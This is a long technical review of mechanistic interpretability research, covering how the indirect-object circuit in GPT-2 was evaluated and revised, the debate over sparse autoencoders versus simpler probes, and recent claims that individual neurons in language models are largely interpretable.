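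Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation from one sentence to the next, so the circuit can behave quite differently from the model on many sentences even when the average is near 100%.

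Some of this depends on what the test is meant to measure. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so to pass the test a circuit must include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their average over sentences of the same template preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

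They showed this most clearly on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where they could look up the true circuit. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to get it partly wrong. But the reference circuit listed the connections needed under zero ablation, while the algorithms ablated by substituting activations from other inputs. When both used the same kind of ablation, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. A circuit's score therefore means little unless researchers also report exactly how they tested it, but a shared convention could fix this.

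### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To make sure they had found all the name-movers, they removed the three they knew about, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Eight other heads had made up for the loss. A researcher who ablated only the name-movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in models of many sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this compensation to find heads missing from a circuit. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name-movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. If removing a head lowers the score by 0.02 points in the intact model but by 0.5 once the name-movers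 are gone (invented numbers), the head is probably a backup. The ranking placed a true backup above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

At least some of the compensation comes from a head that was already active, although the name "backup" suggests heads that are idle until something breaks. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studies a negative head, which lowers the logits of names that the model is about to output. When the name-movers are removed, this head has less to suppress and lowers "Mary" by less, so the logit difference recovers without any head taking over.

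Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea to the backup heads. They change the strength of an earlier signal, λ, in steps instead of deleting it, and fit a line to each later component's contribution:

contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −0.5 with the signal at full strength (λ = 1) and +1 with no signal (λ = 0). Someone who saw only the effect of deleting the signal would think the component had switched on, when it had already been active and opposing the signal. Of the ten indirect-object heads that the intervention could reach, seven had contributions that fitted a line, and all seven had a negative γ.

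That explanation is probably incomplete. Three heads did not fit it, and Ahmad and colleagues did most of their work on a different task, judging statements true or false. McDougall and colleagues had also found that the backup heads compensate through a different mechanism than the negative heads do. Researchers in 2026 are still explaining an oddity that the original paper reported, as usually happens with anomalies in a working science.

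### Patching along a single direction

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant, and patching can do the reverse. Researchers who want to find a feature, not just the head that carries it, often patch only one direction within an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations on two prompts, the patched activation is

b + (a·v − b·v)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can mislead. For example, an activation might have two entries. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on the other, but has no effect on anything later in the model. The second would change the answer if it varied, but it is 0 on both prompts. The two activations are then a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Along v = (0.71, 0.71), a·v − b·v is about 1.41, so patching from a into b adds 1.41v, or about (1, 1), to b and gives (0, 1). The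 second entry is now 1 and the answer changes as if v carried the information, even though the model never uses this route when it runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in the indirect-object task. When they searched one MLP layer for the best direction, they found one that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that such directions are illusory. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for position that passed further checks, and they knew where to look because of the earlier work on the circuit. An exemplar is useful because researchers need some idea of the right answer to notice that a new tool has gone wrong.

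### Sentences that break the algorithm

The algorithm that Casper tested discards repeated names, so it should fail if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had already tried such sentences. When they repeated "Mary" in an extra sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They had used their knowledge of the circuit to find a real weakness, though they admitted that someone could have found it without the circuit. But the model was right on most of the sentences for which the algorithm gives no answer.

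Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences:

| Times "Mary" occurs | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. Wang and colleagues had found that the only important route into the duplicate-token heads started at the second "John", so the test cut all other routes. In the new sentences, those heads could therefore detect that "John" was repeated but not that "Mary" was, and the circuit had little chance of error. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", without adding any heads, the circuit's score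 fell to 77% of the model's.

The components had therefore kept the same functions, but the proposed algorithm was too simple. The model detects both repetitions and must then select one. One previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary", but this explains only part of the selection.

The circuit also often fails to match the model on ordinary sentences that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the circuit's faithfulness at 0.956. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. The model gets under 1% of sentences wrong, so these barely affect an average. Restoring omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% on new sentences, and lowered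 agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did pushing the output towards "John". The heads that Wang and colleagues left out therefore account for much of why the model makes mistakes, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

### Ordinary refinement or a missing standard

The circuit has held up well as a description of what particular heads do. Four years of scrutiny have not overturned the claims that name-mover heads copy names and that S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers. The later work looks like ordinary refinement. Other groups started from the same 26 heads, which let them correct the algorithm, add connections and offer better accounts of the backup heads.

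The claim that these heads are the circuit for the task has held up less well, because researchers have never agreed on what would make it true. The simpler circuit of 2022 has about 13 heads and the full one has 26, while Zhang and colleagues' version adds 63 combinations of head and position. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, needed only three heads. They looked for heads that could change the model's answer if given activations from another sentence, rather than heads that could do the task with the rest ablated. Each circuit is a reasonable answer to the question its researchers asked. When Clairaut corrected the calculation of the moon's perigee, everyone could see that he had succeeded because they already agreed on the motion he had to explain. Wang and colleagues had no agreed target of this kind, and later researchers have proposed several different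 ones.

To see how much this matters, someone could test Zhang and colleagues' circuit, unchanged, on sentences that repeat both names, using several kinds of ablation suited to the same question. Zhang and colleagues chose their additions to reproduce errors on ordinary sentences under one kind of ablation. If the circuit matched the model's answers throughout, including the wrong ones, the competing tests would be approximate measures of the same thing and the disputes would be about detail. If it failed, and only a circuit built for a particular test could pass that test, then "the circuit for this task" would have no meaning apart from the test, and the field would never have had an agreed solution to its best-known solved problem.

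## The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues explained the indirect-object task in terms of whole attention heads, some of which carry several signals at once. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide cleaner units than heads or neurons, and in 2023 and 2024 much of the field worked on improving SAEs. In 2025 Google DeepMind, a leading developer of SAEs, stopped prioritizing them.

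### Why researchers expected cleaner units

*Toy Models of Superposition* had given researchers reason to think such units exist. Elhage and colleagues made up lists of features, trained small networks to compress each list into fewer numbers and rebuild it, and varied how often the features occurred. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

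The main result is that networks use superposition when features are rare, because interference then hurts performance less than leaving features out would. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so a language model might do the same on a much larger scale. The experiment could not show that language models do this, because the researchers had put the features in the data themselves. But if a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, a suitable method should be able to recover the list.

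An SAE attempts this by encoding an activation and then rebuilding it:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the activation and f is a long list of latent values, most of them zero because ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. The loss is the squared error of the reconstructed activation, x̂, plus a penalty for every active latent, scaled by λ.

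Suppose the dictionary holds the same three directions as the earlier example of superposition, (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), and the activation is (2, 0). The lists f = (2, 0, 0) and f = (3, 1, 1) both rebuild it exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the first list and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

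### Rapid progress in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the method to a one-layer transformer. The researchers found latents that responded to recognisable kinds of text, such as DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a high value, Claude described itself as the bridge. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

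The early SAEs suffered from shrinkage, which the small example also shows. If the SAE reports 1.8 instead of 2, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.04, but the charge falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The total is now 0.76, so training teaches the SAE to underestimate the feature. Between May and July 2024, researchers published three fixes:

- Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether a latent is on and another to estimate its strength.
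- TopK SAEs drop the charge, keep the k largest latent values and set the others to zero.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero and leave the rest alone.

With k = 1, or a threshold of 0.5, the example gives 2 again.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight versions of the SAE from October 2023 to December 2024. This work was normal science by almost any test. Different groups worked on the same problem and built on one another's solutions. For a while they also had an agreed standard, which the field usually lacks. They compared SAEs by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents.

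The standard turned out to be poor. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own entry, and so get a perfect score with one active latent at a time while explaining nothing.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a latent from the smaller one often splits into several narrower latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured this on the task of recognising a word's first letter. They trained one probe on the best latent for each letter and another on the best two. Adding the second latent hardly helped for N but raised accuracy sharply for L, which suggested that the SAE had split "starts with L" between two latents.

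They also found absorption, where a general latent stays off in cases that a more specific latent covers. The penalty on active latents encourages this. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with L" and another for "lion", with directions at right angles, and both features have a strength of 1. Using both latents incurs a penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the "lion" latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent alone can rebuild the activation with a value of √2, and the penalty falls to 0.4 × 1.41 ≈ 0.57. But the "starts with L" latent then no longer responds to "lion".

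Absorption is worse than splitting for a safety researcher, because it makes a latent that looks reliable miss some cases. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that might respond to 95% of the words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap, and reading the passages that activate the latent most would not reveal it. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so scaling up did not look like a solution.

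Splitting would matter less if it eventually stopped at features that could not be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared a small SAE with a larger one and found that neither dictionary was the list of basic features researchers had hoped for. When they moved latents from the large SAE into the small one, some added information the small one had missed, so the small dictionary was incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the large dictionary, and many of that dictionary's entries broke down into more general ones. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

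The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with its closest available partner in another, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions were each within about 45 degrees. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M the figure was 42%, and across nine training runs about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE were not shared with any of the others.

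Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so a single run evidently misses many meaningful latents. The older ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and previous studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap between runs, but larger dictionaries overlapped less. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its first public collection. Another group had reported that SAEs from neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models matched well, probably partly because they shared a seed.

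### Readable latents in random networks

Researchers often judge latents by whether a language model can describe them. The language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. It then has to use the description to recognise which words in new passages activate the latent.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, yet in the largest, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the descriptions scored about as well as for the trained network. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers also gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Text has a sparse structure, since any particular word is usually absent, and a random network may pass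 that structure on.

The latents themselves differed. In the random networks they tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues had therefore shown that an average readability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

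In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs could recover known features from synthetic activations. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

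When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. But the researchers had set k to the correct number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right value of k for a real language model, or whether the same value suits every text.

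Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These handicapped versions did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on the standard tests:

| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
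| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the handicaps was mild, since it let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an SAE can learn a lot within that limit. The results are stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs, but researchers had relied on those tests to show that SAEs worked.

### SAEs against simpler methods

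By early 2025 several groups had decided to judge SAEs by what people could do with them. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intentions. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then tested the probes on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected an SAE to help most on this unfamiliar data, because a probe that used only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

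An ordinary linear probe scored an almost perfect 0.999 AUROC on the new material. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) No single SAE latent could properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new material. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

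The SAEs also lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on the new material. Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations, including that harmful intent is too vague to have its own latent even in a perfect dictionary. They judged that SAEs and related methods were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon, and moved most of their effort to other work.

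They based this decision on more than one experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 datasets, with little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs. They tested whether someone who picks the best available method using validation data would get better results with SAE probes among the options, rather than whether an SAE could ever win. On average, adding SAE probes did not improve the results.

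For example, a latent for "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every word of a prompt instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same at first, as the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the ordinary probes every word too, that share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that this happened repeatedly, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

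Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in text and of steering a model to write about them. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. These are the average results on Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
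| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It takes seconds to compute, and it beat the SAEs at both tasks. But the last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection. Wu and colleagues had taken the labels from an automatic system. When they used examples to choose the latent instead, detection improved greatly but steering did not.

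In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also found a way to improve steering. They matched latents with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches, such as a latent that responded to posts about baseball. Steering with these latents was about as good as LoRA on several of the sites, though still worse than prompting.

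The comparison favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had already found a good latent, and took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had used other concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, so they may have been easier. The study still shows that some latents have the effects their labels suggest, which AxBench had made doubtful, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

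All three 2025 studies relied mainly on SAEs from Gemma Scope, so they are less independent than they look, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 with SAEs from another group. The results may be weaker evidence about SAEs on much larger models, where fewer outside researchers can run the comparison.

### The case for SAEs as a tool for discovery

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on the ground that they don't need such examples, in the 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If they are right, the studies of harmful intent and baseball tested SAEs on the wrong task.

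Some of the best examples come from the critics' own work. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect bad grammar. Its activations conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong.

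However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same faults with an ordinary probe, by reading the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels. They still saw a possible advantage for SAEs, because a probe gives one direction that may mix several patterns, while an SAE can list them separately. Researchers have also used SAEs to look for objectives that others had hidden in a model, which is closer to the use Peng and colleagues have in mind.

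There is also some theoretical support. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that a network's activations contain enough information to recover every underlying feature under certain conditions, mainly that at most k features are present at once and that no two different combinations of k features produce the same activation. The three directions in the earlier example meet the second condition if only one feature is present at a time. They don't if two can be present and features can have negative values, because (½, √3/2) could then mean one unit each of the first two features or minus one unit of the third. The proof doesn't guarantee that SAE training will find the features, and no one has checked the conditions for the full set of features in a language model.

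Karvonen and colleagues offer better evidence that SAEs can improve. They tested more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures, and the original ReLU version did worse than the others on five. The greatest gains came from Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that general concepts keep their own latents. By the old standard, how well an SAE rebuilds activations, they were slightly worse than some other SAEs, but they did best on five measures, including absorption and how cleanly an SAE separates different concepts.

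Progress on other measures was slight or negative. Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better and had more readable latents, but most kinds got worse at separating concepts as they grew. Scores for detecting a concept with a single latent barely differed between versions, and simpler methods still beat SAEs on several of the tasks. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on one of the separation tests when the model was Pythia 160M instead of Gemma 2 2B. In the later experiment with hidden features of unequal frequency, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three kinds that recovered less than 10% of the features.

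### Where SAEs stand in 2026

Some researchers kept the sparse dictionary but changed what they applied it to. Transcoders, such as the one behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, approximate a model's MLPs. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, or for two models being compared. Researchers can use these methods to answer questions that they cannot answer with an ordinary SAE, such as how one feature leads to another, but the dictionaries are still trained for accuracy and sparsity. Smith and colleagues included transcoders and crosscoders in their pessimistic forecast.

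The anomalies persist. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can behave alike without having learned the same features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among latents. Simple methods also remain hard to beat. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, in which difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

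Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 SAE studies and concluded that many apparent disagreements arise because the studies test different claims. An SAE might recover planted features, have readable latents, reveal steps the model uses, or help with a practical task, and success at one does not imply success at the others. This explains how SAEs could look successful in 2024 and disappointing a year later. It also means that the field's agreed score had never measured most of what researchers wanted from SAEs.

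SAEs have become an ordinary research tool. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same year it cut back its research on SAEs, and other groups use SAEs to find hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. But few researchers now treat a latent as a basic feature of the network just because an SAE found it.

The two sides agree on that much. They also accept that a probe is usually the better choice for a known concept with good labels, and that accurate reconstruction does not prove an SAE has found the right features. They disagree about how much more work SAEs deserve. Smith and colleagues say they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems, and admit that it is very hard to tell which flaws are fixable.

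To test fairly whether SAEs help with discovery, someone could hide several unusual behaviours in a model and give teams equal time to find them, some with SAEs and others with only probes, prompts and the model's outputs. If the SAE teams regularly found behaviours that the others missed, critics would have good reason to reconsider. If the SAE teams did no better, or did just as well with SAEs whose directions were random, defenders would have to give up their best argument.

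## Neurons or parameters as the basic unit instead

Researchers turned to SAEs because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors and *Zoom In*, agreed. In October 2026 he explained why he had changed his mind in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the field misread its best-known evidence and that the rapid normal science he wants can begin without a second network to untangle the first. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an OpenAI researcher known as roon responded that alignment could at last become a normal science.

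### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-to-dog circuit

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. People can find something in common between almost any two objects, so a V shape that accounted only for cats and cars would be weak evidence. The flames and water jets make the explanation more convincing, because nobody would have expected a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them.

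The other example is the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector feeds several neurons that seem to detect dogs. In 2020 Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. In the new account, the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs.

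Leiphone describes how feature visualization could have caused the mistake. InceptionV1's training images include far more dogs than cars, so the search for an image that activates a neuron tends to get stuck on a dog. A researcher who looked only at the resulting image would conclude that the neuron detected dogs.

Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other in print. Correcting two examples doesn't refute superposition, because Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use it. But the examples had persuaded many people that large networks use it too.

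### Recursive generalization

Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who compared only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated.

The superposition theory predicts that a network short of neurons will start to combine unrelated features that rarely occur together, while recursive generalization predicts that each neuron will cover a broader range of related things. To test this, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, the layer with the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. One of the ten neurons came to detect curves and rings of every orientation, and two others covered round shapes.

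This result supports recursive generalization, but the test may have been easy. The shapes an early layer detects resemble one another and occur in many images, whereas superposition should matter most for rare features. Cammarata's other experiment covers more of the network. He trained an image classifier of about the same size as InceptionV1 on the same data, but with a modern design called ConvNeXt, in which layers add to a running total much as they do in a transformer. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but 99 to 100% of those in the new network were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had, for example, a single neuron for many kinds of car.

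Cammarata therefore blames old architectures and weak tools for much of the mess. If he is right, some of the evidence against neurons as the basic unit may apply only to old networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and finds that neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations. But it studies AlexNet, which is even older than InceptionV1.

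Gorton's work on the curve detectors is harder to explain away, because some SAE latents filled gaps between the orientations the neurons covered. Cammarata reports that SAE latents responded several times more broadly than the neurons. Since an SAE's latents depend on its penalty and random seed, either result could come from the SAE rather than from InceptionV1.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate g and a second number u, both computed from the residual stream:

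activation = SiLU(g) × u
stream ← stream + activation × w

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, and w is the neuron's fixed output vector. If g is 3, the neuron adds about 5.7w to the stream when u is 2 and about −5.7w when u is −2. A neuron can therefore change the stream in two opposite directions, which Cammarata calls its poles.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% have no clear explanation yet. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2. DeepTech warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the models, tools and standards were different. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the newer figure, because a neuron with one pole for baseball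 and the other for tax law would count as two successes.

Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and on what they count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. But the tool causes some failures. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text, which hid the fact that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

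A blind test is better evidence than the estimate. One AI agent described a neuron, and a second agent, which had no access to the neuron, used the description to write new text that should activate it and similar text that should not. In a random sample of 200 neurons, 76% of the texts meant to activate their neurons did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts meant not to. These figures leave out descriptions the researchers could not properly evaluate, but the test does cover near misses.

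### Removing the weak activations

A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the MLPs are split into small "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. A hypothetical loss of 2.0 would have risen to 2.058, and the model would typically have given the right token about 6% less probability.

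They also grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier parts of the model that caused the activation and the later parts that used it. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, was used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because the passages where the neuron fired were compared with random text. A description that just said "Colorado" would do well when few random passages mention the state. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching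 the neuron off. A description that only named the topic the neuron responded to most could not do that, because the size of each activation matters too.

The experiment with 320 neurons used a single model and left its "shared expert", which processes every token, intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) therefore repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It found how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons.

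| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed still rises because the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. In the model Goodfire tested, counting the shared expert raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%, although a better way of choosing neurons lowers it to 12%.

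Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, there could be too many for anyone to read. At one minute each, reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take a person more than two years of office hours. The count overstates the problem for someone with a narrower question, such as whether the model is lying, because the model needs many of those neurons for grammar and other routine work unrelated to that question.

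inneratom-ai also questions how selective the expert neurons really are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly legal text will look like a specialist in law, even if it would respond to other things given the chance. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The team has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

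### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic Fellows study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which connects the seemingly unrelated topics. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

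Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to another layer, it usually kept roughly the same meaning. They often had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. However, the J-lens reads concepts as single tokens, so the study may have missed outputs that no single word expresses.

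*NeuronScope* (2026) instead separates the conditions that activate a neuron and groups them by meaning. One version found about five groups per neuron in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result, because a neuron could respond in five kinds of context and add only one concept in each. Such a neuron would be polysemantic by *NeuronScope*'s count but not by Shone and Dunlap's.

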